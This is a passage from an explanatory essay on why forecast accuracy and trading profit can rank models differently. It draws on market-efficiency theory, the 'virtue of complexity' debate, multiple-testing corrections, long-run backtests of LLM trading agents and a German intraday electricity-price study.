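Briola and colleagues explain that the filter breaks up the sequence of signals, so the trader may know when to open a position but not when to close it. They call the score a probability, but it measures correct trades as a share of all possible transactions, not of executed trades. A trader who made only 20 of 100 possible transactions, all of them correctly, would score 20%. Some of the decline in the last column therefore comes from trading less. The study shows that high accuracy on individual forecasts is not enough to run this trading rule well, but it does not establish that the filtered signals would lose money.

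### What an efficient market allows

A market may be efficient even if some price changes are predictable, as long as traders cannot profit from them. In his 1978 paper *Some Anomalous Evidence Regarding Market Efficiency*, Michael Jensen judges efficiency by economic profit, the profit left after all costs and a fair reward for risk. By this standard, bid–ask bounce is not evidence of inefficiency, no matter how accurately someone can predict it.

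Directional accuracy above 50% is consistent with an efficient market. Someone who always predicts a rise in the S&P 500 is right more than half the time, but the gain from holding shares may only be fair compensation for the risk. High accuracy can also come from predictable volatility, or from predicting moves too small to cover trading costs.

In *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (2004), Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger define market efficiency relative to the information, forecasting models and search methods available at the time. If a neural network from 2026 earns a profit in a backtest on 1990 prices, traders in 1990 did not necessarily overlook an opportunity, because they had neither the network nor the computers to run it.

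They also argue that a profitable pattern tends to disappear once enough traders know about it. Suppose a share rises by an average of 0.30% in the day after a certain kind of announcement, and a trade costs 0.10%. The first traders to notice this make an average of 0.20% after costs. As more traders compete to buy, the price starts to jump as soon as the announcement appears. Once that jump reaches 0.20%, the average rise over the rest of the day is only 0.10%, which just covers the cost of the trade.

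If returns are normally distributed, a forecast of "up" is still right 62% of the time measured from the price before the announcement, and 54% of the time measured from the price after the jump. The expected net profit is zero even though both figures exceed 50%. A researcher who keeps measuring from the pre-announcement price might not notice that the expected profit has gone.

### Why some profit has to remain

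Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already contained all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay for research, and the information would stop reaching prices. According to Marinelli and Weissensteiner's *On the relation between forecast precision and trading profitability of financial analysts* (2013), Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that gathering information is worthwhile until its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit. A fund that spends €1 million a year on research and earns €1 million from it after trading costs has a real forecasting advantage but no economic profit. If a study left out the cost of research, the €1 million in earnings would look like evidence of an inefficient market.

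*Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) cites a theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey to argue that informed traders will not trade unless there are uninformed traders to profit from. Polymarket seems to have many uninformed traders. The Block's *Skilled Polymarket traders are a 3% minority* describes a study that attributes the accuracy of the platform's prices to the 3.14% of accounts it classed as skilled winners. The study also found that profit alone was a poor way to identify these accounts, so the traders who profit most are not necessarily the ones who make prices accurate.

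Trading costs can also keep information out of prices. A trader who thinks a $0.50 contract is worth $0.52 has no reason to buy it if the trade costs $0.03. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) argues that noisy trading conditions produce noisier prices. Yet *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found that prices were more accurate in markets with wider spreads, and suggests that specialists dominate these niche markets. A wide spread is therefore not a reliable sign that prices are easy to beat, and it makes any error more expensive to exploit.

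### When a more precise analyst earns less

Marinelli and Weissensteiner's own contribution is a mathematical model in which better forecasts can lead to lower profits. Several analysts estimate the value of a company, and a market maker sets the price at a weighted average of their estimates. Each analyst buys if their estimate is above the price and sells if it is below. The true value then becomes known. The estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors. If σ₁ is the standard deviation of one analyst's error, σₚ that of the price's error, and ρ the correlation between them, then

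expected profit = √(2/π) × (σₚ² − ρσ₁σₚ) / √(σ₁² + σₚ² − 2ρσ₁σₚ)

The profit is positive when ρ is less than σₚ/σ₁, the same condition that applied to forecasters who bet against prediction-market prices. What is new is that the analyst's own estimate affects the price. Suppose there are two analysts and the price is the simple average of their estimates. The second analyst's error has a standard deviation of €1, and the correlation between the two analysts' errors is 0.5. The formula gives these profits for the first analyst:

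| Standard deviation of the first analyst's error | Expected profit per trade |
|---|---|
| Almost zero | €0.40 |
| €0.20 | €0.42 |
| €0.50 | €0.35 |
| €1.00 | €0.00 |
| €1.50 | −€0.38 |

In this example, the first analyst earns slightly more with a typical error of €0.20 than with almost no error. The two analysts tend to make errors in the same direction, so a small error by the first pushes the price further from the true value, but the first analyst usually still chooses the right side of the trade. Marinelli and Weissensteiner prove that greater precision can lower an analyst's profit only if the analyst's errors are positively correlated with the combined errors of the others. The effect is small here, and over most of the range a more precise analyst earns more.

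The market maker's choice of weights matters more than this reversal. When both analysts have a typical error of €1, a simple average is the best way to combine their estimates, and neither makes a profit. If the market maker used the optimal weights in every row, all the profits would be zero. Marinelli and Weissensteiner show that, in general, when the price correctly reflects everyone's information, each analyst's expected profit is zero, however precise their forecasts are.

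Evidence on real analysts is mixed. Marinelli and Weissensteiner cite two studies in which recommendations from the analysts with the most accurate earnings forecasts earned higher returns than those from the least accurate. But both studies measured accuracy and returns over the same period, so an investor could not have known in advance which analysts to follow. Two other studies they cite found no significant differences in analysts' trading performance after costs.

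### Why a missing profit does not prove efficiency

A trading rule can fail to make money even in an inefficient market. The model may be poor, the rule may turn good forecasts into poor trades, or the researcher may have assumed higher costs than a professional trader would pay. Failure is evidence against that combination of model, rule and costs, but another might succeed.

A test of efficiency also needs a theory of how much reward investors should receive for risk. Suppose a strategy earns 4% a year above the risk-free rate. The market is inefficient if a fair reward for the strategy's risk is 1%, but not if the fair reward is 4%. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, because every such test evaluates market efficiency and the theory of risk together.

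Even a large and lasting profit can be hard to detect. Suppose a strategy earns an average of 0.02% a day after costs, or about 5% a year, with a daily standard deviation of 1%. If daily profits are independent, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 15,500 trading days of data, or 61 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the profit. A test on two or three years of data would usually find no significant profit, whether or not the market was efficient.

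## How do overfitting and regularisation affect the two rankings?

An overfitted model tends to produce forecasts that are both too large and unreliable. If their only fault is size, their errors grow, but they get the direction right just as often, so a trader who bets only on direction earns the same. If they are unreliable, accuracy and profit both fall. Regularisation mainly corrects the size of forecasts, though it can also change their direction.

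### Forecasts that are too large

Researchers who forecast returns often report an out-of-sample R², the proportion by which the forecasts reduce the mean squared error compared with a benchmark. Let *f* be the forecast return and *r* the actual return, and let E stand for an average. Against a benchmark that always forecasts zero,

R² = 1 − E[(*r* − *f*)²] / E[*r*²] = (2E[*fr*] − E[*f*²]) / E[*r*²]

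E[*fr*] is the average profit of a trader whose position is proportional to the forecast. E[*f*²] depends only on how large the forecasts are, not on whether they are right.

Tripling every forecast triples E[*fr*] but multiplies E[*f*²] by nine, which can make R² negative. A trader whose positions are proportional to the forecast earns three times as much at three times the risk, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. A trader who buys or sells one share according to the sign of the forecast makes the same trades.

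To see how R² depends on scale, let ρ = E[*fr*] / √(E[*f*²]E[*r*²]), which is the correlation between forecasts and returns when both average zero. If ρ is positive and the forecasts are *k* times their ideal size, then

R² = ρ²(2*k* − *k*²)

The best possible value is ρ², at *k* = 1. R² is negative whenever the forecasts are more than twice their ideal size.

Random noise in the forecasts also lowers R², but does more damage. The table compares the two problems when returns and forecasts are normally distributed with mean zero and 1% of return variance is predictable. Profit is calculated for positions proportional to the forecast and scaled so that the first row equals 1.

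| Forecast | R² | Accuracy | Average profit | Sharpe ratio per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictable part of the return | 1% | 53.2% | 1 | 0.10 |
| The same forecast, tripled | −3% | 53.2% | 3 | 0.10 |
| The predictable part plus noise with four times its variance | −3% | 51.4% | 1 | 0.045 |
| The noisy forecast, divided by five | 0.2% | 51.4% | 0.2 | 0.045 |

The tripled forecast and the noisy one have the same R², but the tripled one predicts the direction correctly more often and has more than twice the Sharpe ratio. Dividing the noisy forecast by five makes its R² positive without making it any more useful for choosing a direction.

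These differences in R² are large for this field. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that the R² of return forecasts rarely exceeds 5%, and uses a forecast of zero as the benchmark for complex models. A low R² may understate how predictable returns are, as in the table's third row, where 1% of the variance is predictable but the R² is −3%. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses the imperfect results of models with up to 20,000 inputs to estimate a lower bound on true predictability.

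### When shrinkage changes the direction

The simplest kind of regularisation multiplies every forecast by the same positive number below one. This can improve R² but leaves every predicted direction unchanged, so accuracy and the profit from one-unit trades stay the same. However, rescaling can change which forecasts pass a fixed cut-off.

Most penalties do not shrink everything equally. Ridge regression, a common method, chooses coefficients that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty *z* times the sum of the squared coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this multiplies each coefficient by *v*/(*v* + *z*), where *v* is the sum of the input's squared values in the training data. Inputs that vary little therefore shrink the most. Suppose *z* is 1, and *v* is 9 for one input and 1 for another:

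| | Contribution of input 1 | Contribution of input 2 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.40% | −0.50% | −0.10% |
| Ridge penalty | +0.36% | −0.25% | +0.11% |

The penalty changes the forecast from a fall to a rise. This change may improve accuracy if the second coefficient was mostly noise, or reduce accuracy if it reflected a real relationship.

Shrinking forecasts towards a non-zero average can also change their sign. If the average return is 0.6%, moving a forecast of −0.2% halfway towards that average gives +0.2%. With enough shrinkage, the model becomes the "always up" forecaster.

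The type of penalty can affect the profit ranking too. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) used 180 months of data to compare a dense portfolio model, which gives some weight to almost every input, with a sparse one, which gives most inputs a weight of zero. The dense model had the higher Sharpe ratio with 1,000 candidate inputs per month of data, but the sparse model had the higher ratio with 2.4 million.

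### Twelve thousand inputs and twelve months of data

The best-known claim that a model can have a poor R² and still be profitable comes from Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024. They used data from 1926 to 2020 to forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 standard variables, including dividend yields, interest rates and the previous month's return. To build more complex models, they turned these variables into up to 12,000 "random Fourier features", which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the variables. Each month they fitted a ridge regression to the previous 12, 60 or 120 months and took a position proportional to the forecast for the next month.

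When an ordinary regression has about as many inputs as observations, small changes in the data can produce huge changes in the coefficients. With many more inputs than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Ridge regression with a vanishingly small penalty, known as "ridgeless" regression, selects the set with the smallest sum of squares. Adding inputs after they outnumber the observations can therefore make the forecasts smaller and more stable, as adding a penalty would.

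The information ratio is the average return that market exposure does not explain, divided by the volatility of that unexplained return.

| Training window | Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 inputs, ridgeless | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 12 months | 15 inputs, heavy penalty | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 12,000 inputs, heavy penalty | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
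| 60 months | 15 inputs, heavy penalty | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 months | 12,000 inputs, heavy penalty | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 120 months | 15 inputs, heavy penalty | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months | 12,000 inputs, heavy penalty | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The clearest case of a negative R² with a good Sharpe ratio is the 15-input model with a 12-month window, not the most complex model. Its forecasts may have been too large. If the size of the forecasts was unrelated to the size of the returns, an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.46 implies a best possible R² of about 1.7%. Forecasts 2.8 times their ideal size would lower R² to −3.8%. Kelly and colleagues make the same point about scale and conclude that R² is generally a poor measure of a forecast's economic value.

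With the longer windows, the complex model has the higher R² but the simple one has the higher Sharpe ratio. The differences in Sharpe ratio are small, though, because even with about 90 years of data each ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The complex model has the higher information ratio because more of the simple model's return came from holding the market.

Kelly and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two rankings agree if the researcher uses the best possible penalty at each level of complexity. R² and the Sharpe ratio then both rise as the model becomes more complex. The theorem assumes that even the largest model omits part of the true relationship or only just captures it, so each added input improves the approximation. A small model that already contained every relevant input would do better than a large one.

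### Did the complex model learn anything?

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the 12,000-input strategy's profit did not come from learning. When a ridgeless regression has more inputs than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window, so with a 12-month window the model can only combine the last 12 monthly returns.

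The weights depend on how similar the 15 variables were in each past month to their current values. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months is close to

similarity = exp(−2 × squared distance between the variables)

At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14. Because most of the variables change slowly, the most similar months are usually the most recent ones, so recent returns get the most weight. When the variables are volatile, all the past months are less similar and the position shrinks. The result is a momentum strategy, which bets that recent returns will continue and takes smaller positions in volatile periods.

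Nagel built a simple version of this strategy that gives the latest month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides this weighted average by the average variance of the 15 variables. He compared it with the ridgeless 12,000-input model on the real data and on two altered versions. In one, he added artificial returns that tended to reverse. In the other, he randomly flipped the sign of each month's unexpected change in each variable, which destroyed much of the variables' information about returns but preserved their persistence and changing volatility.

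| Information ratio | 12,000 inputs | Simple strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns that tend to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Scrambled variables | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The complex model kept betting on momentum when returns began to reverse, and it did not do much worse with scrambled variables. Neither result would be expected if it had learned from its training data. Its loss in the reversal test is not quite statistically significant (*t* = −1.8), but the result with scrambled variables is hard to explain if the model was extracting useful information from them. On the real data, the simple strategy and the market together explain about two thirds of the complex model's abnormal return, and the rest is not statistically significant.

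Kelly and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that their strategy earned significantly more than a 12-month momentum strategy could explain, and that the fastest-changing variables contributed most. For example, removing the previous month's market return lowered the monthly R² by 1.9 percentage points. But their comparison used an ordinary momentum strategy, which, unlike Nagel's, does not adjust its positions to the volatility of the 15 variables.

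In *Simplified: A Closer Look at the Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), Daniel Buncic objects to how Kelly and colleagues averaged their results. They drew the random features 1,000 times, calculated a Sharpe ratio for each draw and averaged the ratios. According to Nagel, Buncic found that the advantage of complexity disappears if the researcher averages the forecasts first and calculates one Sharpe ratio. CXO Advisory's *Complexity, or Simplicity?* describes Buncic's paper.

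An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose each draw of a small model has a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, and the returns from different draws have a correlation of 0.25. Averaging many of these forecasts cancels much of the noise and doubles the Sharpe ratio to 0.4. A 12,000-input model gives almost the same forecast on every draw, so averaging barely helps it. If the larger model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 before averaging, it loses its lead over the small model.

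Buncic also questioned fitting the models without an intercept, the constant term in a regression. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reports that simple models had higher Sharpe ratios once he included an intercept and changed the averaging.

Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi study a different problem, noise in the inputs, in *The Limited Virtue of Complexity in a Noisy World* (April 2025, as identified in CXO Advisory's *Factor Model Complexity Versus Predictive Power*, 2025). According to the Oxford-Man Institute's summary, more complex models can predict returns better with suitable regularisation, but both R² and the Sharpe ratio fall as the inputs become noisier. The decline is convex, so the first increases in noise do the most harm. When researchers observe only some of the relevant inputs, adding more improves the portfolio up to a point and then makes it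 worse. Unlike an error of scale, input noise damages both measures.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the number of inputs, from its effective complexity, which also depends on regularisation. In response to Buncic, they argue that an average of many small models is itself a complex model, so its success is not evidence for simplicity. According to the lecture slides, they left out the intercept so that the well-known momentum effect would not drive the model. They say that models with an intercept closely resemble momentum strategies.

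They also ran a placebo test with artificial variables that were as persistent as the real ones, and the strategy was not as successful with them. Nagel objects that these variables had constant volatility, so the test removed the changes in volatility that determine when the strategy makes smaller bets. His scrambled variables keep those changes, and the strategy is still profitable with them.

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) reports results consistent with Nagel's. It compared the 12,000-input model with an intercept-only model, which forecasts the average return of the 12 months it is fitted to. With heavy regularisation, the two models had nearly identical Sharpe ratios. Without it, the 12,000-input model had an R² of −1% to −2% in the study's three sets of results, and its returns had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.91 with those of the intercept-only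 model.

These objections don't affect the general argument about R², which follows from the identity and does not depend on this dataset. But there is only weak evidence that the complex model learned anything valuable from 12 months of data. A simple momentum rule earned a higher information ratio, and Nagel shows that almost all the gains from both strategies came before or during the 1970s. He does not reject complex models in general, and thinks they are more likely to learn real patterns from windows of several decades.

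### The best of many worthless rules

Overfitting can also come from choosing among finished models or trading rules, just as it can from choosing a cut-off on the test data.

With independent daily returns, the estimated annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless rule has a standard error of about 1/√*Y* after *Y* years. If a researcher tests *N* independent rules, the expected value of the highest estimate is approximately

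expected maximum = (1/√*Y*) × [(1 − *g*)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *g*Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

where *g* is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula gives these Sharpe ratios:

| Number of worthless rules | 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

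In practice, many rules are variations on the same idea, so there are fewer independent tries than rules. If every pair of rules had a correlation of 0.75, the expected maximum would be half as high as it would be for independent rules.

Ranking by accuracy does not avoid the problem. Among 100 worthless models tested on 250 forecasts each, the best would have an expected accuracy of about 58%. It would probably look profitable too, because lucky guesses raise both scores. For worthless forecasts traded one unit at a time, the correlation between estimated accuracy and estimated profit is

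correlation = *M* / √E[*r*²]

where *M* is the average size of a price move. This is about 0.80 when returns are normally distributed with mean zero. The average profit of the most accurate of the 100 models would therefore be about two standard errors above zero. A researcher who chose a model for its accuracy and then found a "significant" profit on the same data would have little extra evidence of skill.

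Halbert White's reality check (2000) is one of several statistical corrections for choosing the best of many rules. It tests whether the best rule beats a benchmark. The researcher adjusts the rules' returns so that none has an average advantage over the benchmark, resamples them together, and records the best result from each resample. If that result is often as good as the one in the real data, the evidence of skill is weak. Resampling the rules together preserves the correlations between them. The method works for accuracy as well as profit.

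Adding very bad rules to the reality check can make it harder to detect a good one. Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability (2005) reduces this problem by dividing each rule's performance by its standard error and limiting the influence of rules that clearly did badly.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio (2014) compares the winning Sharpe ratio with the expected maximum from the formula. It also adjusts for the length of the backtest and for returns that are skewed or have unusually frequent extremes. Suppose the best of 100 independent rules has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is approximately

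Φ((1.5 − 1.13) / 0.447) = 79%

where 0.447 is the standard error, 1/√5. This is well below the 95% that researchers usually require.

The corrections can give different results. In this example, the chance that at least one of 100 worthless rules would reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 is only about 4%, so a test based on the maximum would narrowly reject the hypothesis of no skill at the 5% level. The deflated Sharpe ratio is stricter because it tests whether the rule's true Sharpe ratio is above 1.13, not just above zero.

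All three methods require a count of every rule the researcher tried, including the abandoned ones. Reserving data for a final test helps only if the researcher tests on it only once. A researcher who keeps changing the model until it does well on the reserved data has overfitted to that data too.

### Testing language models as traders

Trading systems based on large language models show how fragile short backtests can be. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that researchers tested several of these systems for less than a year on fewer than ten shares. One study used three shares for three months. Li, Kim and colleagues built FINSABER, a framework for testing such systems on data from 2004 to 2024.

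They first repeated a test of FinMem, a system that uses a language model to read financial information and decide when to buy and sell. The test covered about six months, from October 2022 to April 2023. The table shows annual Sharpe ratios.

| Share | FinMem, original report | FinMem with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem with GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
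| Netflix | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

An annualised Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so most of these differences could easily be luck. Even the original result for Tesla is only about 1.9 standard errors above zero. When Li and colleagues extended the test to up to 20 years, FinMem's Sharpe ratio for Tesla was 0.64, compared with 0.63 from buying and holding. For Netflix it was 0.29, compared with 0.62.

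Backtests on famous shares such as Tesla and Amazon also favour any strategy that buys, since these shares are well known partly because they did well. Li and colleagues therefore selected shares from historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market. They compared two language-model systems, FinMem and FinAgent, with simpler strategies, including ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own past.

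| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, randomly chosen shares | Sharpe ratio, shares with strong momentum | Annual return, shares with strong momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.10 | 14.0% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

FinAgent had the highest annual return on the momentum shares but a much lower Sharpe ratio than ARIMA, so the ranking also depended on whether the measure of profit accounted for risk. After adjusting for market exposure, FinAgent returned 6.6% a year, but the *p*-value was 0.35, which is weak evidence of skill. FinMem did worse partly because it traded too much, and commissions took a share five to nine times as large as FinAgent's.

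Buying and holding beat both systems by a statistically significant margin in all three broader tests for which Li and colleagues report significance. The evidence is probably weaker than the *p*-values (0.012 down to 0.000003) suggest, because shares in the same year tend to move together. But the language models may have seen some of the historical news and prices during training, which should have helped them. Li and colleagues did not tune the simpler rule-based strategies for each period.

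These results are good evidence that the early reports were too optimistic, but weaker evidence about language models in general. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may trade better. The tests also don't show how often the systems predicted direction correctly, so poor forecasts, poor position sizes and excessive trading could all have contributed to the results. Overfitting is also one explanation offered for LightGBM's lower profit on its strongest signals in German electricity.

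### How many trades does it take to detect skill?

Suppose a forecaster is right 52% of the time, and the chance of being right is unrelated to the size of the move. The standard error of the accuracy of *n* independent forecasts is about 0.5/√*n*. For 52% to be two standard errors above 50%, *n* must be

(2 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 2,500

Measuring the same skill by profit takes more trades, because the size of each move adds noise. The expected profit per trade is 0.04*M*, and its standard error is about √(E[*r*²]/*n*). The required number of trades is therefore

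2,500 × E[*r*²] / *M*²

This is about 3,900 if returns are normally distributed and about 6,200 if they follow a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has many more extreme values. In both cases the expected result is two standard errors above the no-skill level, so about half of such tests would still fall short of that threshold.

Profit is sometimes the less noisy score. Suppose returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1% and average 0.05% in the direction the model predicts. The model is again right 52% of the time, but a move of 2% goes in the predicted direction about 55% of the time, while a move of 0.1% does so barely more than half the time. Because the model does better on large moves, its skill shows up sooner in profit than in accuracy.

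| Trades needed to detect 52% accuracy | By accuracy | By profit, normal returns | By profit, Student *t* returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being right is unrelated to the size of the move | 2,500 | 3,900 | 6,200 |
| The average return shifts in the predicted direction | 2,500 | 1,600 | 4,100 |

This fits Anatolyev's simulations, in which a test based on profit detected predictable returns more often than one based on direction. With enough extreme returns, accuracy is the more sensitive measure in both rows. The noise from extreme returns also makes it harder to train a model to maximise profit directly.

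Comparing two models takes even more data. Suppose they disagree on 20% of days, and one is more accurate by one percentage point overall. Over 1,000 days, that means it is right on 105 of the 200 days when they disagree, and the other is right on 95. If being right is unrelated to the size of the move, a difference of two standard errors requires:

| Measure | Trading days | Years |
|---|---|---|
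| Accuracy | 8,000 | 32 |
| Profit, normal returns | 12,600 | 50 |
| Profit, Student *t* returns | 19,700 | 78 |

Most published comparisons are much shorter, so luck alone can make accuracy and profit disagree. If two models are equally good and the size of a move has no bearing on which one is right, the chance that the two scores rank them in opposite orders is approximately

arccos(*M* / √E[*r*²]) / π

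The chance is 21% for normally distributed returns and 28% for the Student *t* distribution. It stays about the same however long the test is, because there is no true difference to detect.

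## Why did accuracy and profit favour different models in a German electricity study?

When Hornek and colleagues tested forecasts of German electricity prices, LightGBM was generally more accurate than logistic regression, but trading on the strongest signals earned more with logistic regression. The researchers suggest that LightGBM overfitted. Logistic regression's strongest signals may instead have come before larger price moves, which would fit the results at least as well. The profits also depend on a reference price at which nobody could trade, so either model's advantage might disappear in a real market.

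Hirsch and colleagues list 18 studies of German intraday price forecasting. This study is the only one of them that forecasts direction, so there is no similar study to check it against.

### How the study worked

Each contract was for electricity delivered during a particular hour. Forecasts were made every minute from three hours before delivery until 35 minutes before it, for a total of 145 per contract. Each predicted whether the average price over the next five minutes would be above the reference price, which was the volume-weighted average of the last four trades. For delivery at 5:00, the forecast made at 2:00 covered trades from 2:00 to 2:05, and the next covered trades from 2:01 to 2:06.

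The test ran from 14 April 2024 to 13 April 2025. Each week, Hornek and colleagues retrained both models on 30 days of earlier data, leaving a one-day gap before the test week. They trained separate models for three periods before delivery: three to two hours, two hours to one hour, and one hour to 30 minutes.

The basic inputs were the contract's own recent prices. Adding limit order book data improved LightGBM's accuracy most. Prices of contracts for earlier hours also helped, while forecasts of demand and renewable generation did not. The final comparison used 11 inputs from the contract's own prices and six from the order book. Those six were the average prices of the best buy and sell offers at three depths.

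The logistic regression had an *l2* penalty, the same kind as in ridge regression. For LightGBM, Hornek and colleagues first transformed the inputs with partial least squares, which merges correlated inputs into weighted combinations that help predict a target. The target here was the average price over the next five minutes, not just its direction. The two models therefore differed in their inputs as well as in their ability to learn non-linear patterns.

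The simulated trader bought at the reference price after an "up" forecast and sold at the average price of the next five minutes, or did the reverse after a "down" forecast. The simulation included no trading costs.

### What exactly did the two scores disagree about?

Hornek and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts by signal strength and plotted accuracy and average profit for the strongest 1%, the strongest 2%, and so on up to the full sample. LightGBM was more accurate in the first two periods and logistic regression in the last, but their summary describes LightGBM as consistently more accurate across the full test set. Both statements could be true if logistic regression was more accurate in the last period only when weaker signals were excluded. If it was also more accurate on the strongest signals in that period, accuracy and profit favoured the same model for those trades.

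The summary also compares LightGBM's accuracy on all forecasts with logistic regression's profit on the strongest ones. These are different sets of trades, so the rankings could differ even if accuracy and profit always ranked the models the same way on the same trades. Comparing the models at equal coverage in the first two periods is cleaner. There, LightGBM does better in the accuracy plots and logistic regression does better in the profit plots at high signal strengths.

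### Why the middle period earned least

Profit per trade was highest in the last period and lowest in the middle one. This surprised Hornek and colleagues because perfect-foresight profit rose steadily from the first period to the last. The profit identity explains the order. The implied profit in the table is (2*a* − 1)*M*, where *a* is LightGBM's accuracy on all forecasts and *M* is the perfect-foresight profit. It is not a result from the study, and it assumes that accuracy was unrelated to the size of the move.

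| Time before delivery | LightGBM accuracy | Perfect-foresight profit per trade | Implied gross profit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 hours | 58.2% | €0.24 | €0.039 |
| 2 hours to 1 hour | 55.9% | €0.29 | €0.034 |
| 1 hour to 30 minutes | 57.3% | €0.48 | €0.070 |

The average move was about 21% larger in the middle period than in the first, but LightGBM's accuracy exceeded 50% by a 28% smaller margin, so the implied profit was lower. LightGBM would have needed an accuracy of 56.8% in the middle period to match the first. In the last period, its accuracy was slightly lower than in the first, but the moves were so much larger that the implied profit was higher.

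The calculation reproduces the order of the profits but not necessarily their size. Weekly accuracy in the first two periods dropped noticeably around August and December 2024, and Hornek and colleagues think volatility caused by solar and wind power may be the reason. If prices moved more in those weeks, the model was right less often when each trade could gain or lose more, and actual profits would be lower than the calculation implies.

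The remaining puzzle is why accuracy was lower in the middle period. Hornek and colleagues suggest that the market may have been more efficient then. Their accuracy figures for different inputs point to another possibility:

| Time before delivery | Own prices only | With order book | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 hours | 51.7% | 58.2% | 6.5 points |
| 2 hours to 1 hour | 51.3% | 55.9% | 4.7 points |
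| 1 hour to 30 minutes | 53.0% | 57.3% | 4.3 points |

Without the order book, the first two periods differed by only half a percentage point, so most of the dip appeared only when the model had access to current offers. An outdated reference price would produce this pattern. When trades are infrequent, the last four trades may be several minutes old, and the order book shows how the price has moved since. Schaurecker, Wozabal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency intraday trading for battery storages*, found that trading on the German market in 2021 grew roughly exponentially as delivery approached. The last four trades would then usually be more recent in the middle period than in the first, so the order book would add less information.

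The last period differs for another reason. Cross-border trading stops one hour before delivery, which changes liquidity and price behaviour so much that *Simulating and analyzing a sparse order book* (2024) excludes the final hour from its data. In an earlier comparison of simple price forecasts, *Comparative Analysis of Baseline Models for Rolling Price Forecasts*, Hornek, Potenciano Menci and colleagues (2024) found that errors were stable from three hours to one hour before delivery, apart from increases around full hours, then jumped and settled at a higher level. That pattern does not distinguish the middle period from the first, though error size is only indirect evidence of whether direction is predictable.

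Greater market efficiency is still a possible explanation, since it would also lower accuracy. But the study did not measure profit at real prices after costs in any period, so it cannot test this explanation.

### Did LightGBM overfit?

Hornek and colleagues argue that logistic regression can learn only linear relationships, which acts as a kind of regularisation and helps it on new data, but they do not test this. In their appendices, they describe the price inputs and their scaling, and test whether different inputs changed LightGBM's accuracy. They do not compare training and test results there, check calibration, or test whether the difference in profit between the two models was statistically significant.

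One result does suggest that LightGBM was prone to overfitting. When Hornek and colleagues combined all the groups of inputs that had individually improved accuracy, the model did worse than it had with only the order book and the contract's own prices. In the first period, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 54.6%. The larger set had about 200 inputs and the smaller one 17, by a count of those they describe. Since the larger set contained all the information in the smaller one, probably either the extra inputs led the model to learn noise or the transformation diluted the useful ones. However, the comparison with logistic regression used the smaller set, where this problem should be less severe.

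Any explanation based on overfitting must also account for LightGBM's higher accuracy on new data in the first two periods. Overfitting could have damaged only the strongest signals. A decision tree can give an extreme probability to a rare combination of inputs that happened to precede several rises during training, and such forecasts would be concentrated among the strongest signals. In that case, LightGBM should lose its lead in accuracy on those signals. If it kept that lead and still earned less, its wrong forecasts must have lost more on average or its correct ones must have earned less.

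### Strong signals before large moves

Two models that trade on every forecast face the same average price move, but the average can differ when each trades only on its strongest signals, because those signals can come at different times. Suppose LightGBM's strongest signals are right 65% of the time on moves that average €0.30, while logistic regression's are right 62% of the time on moves that average €0.50. If each model is equally accurate on large and small moves among these trades, LightGBM earns an average of €0.09 per trade and logistic regression €0.12.

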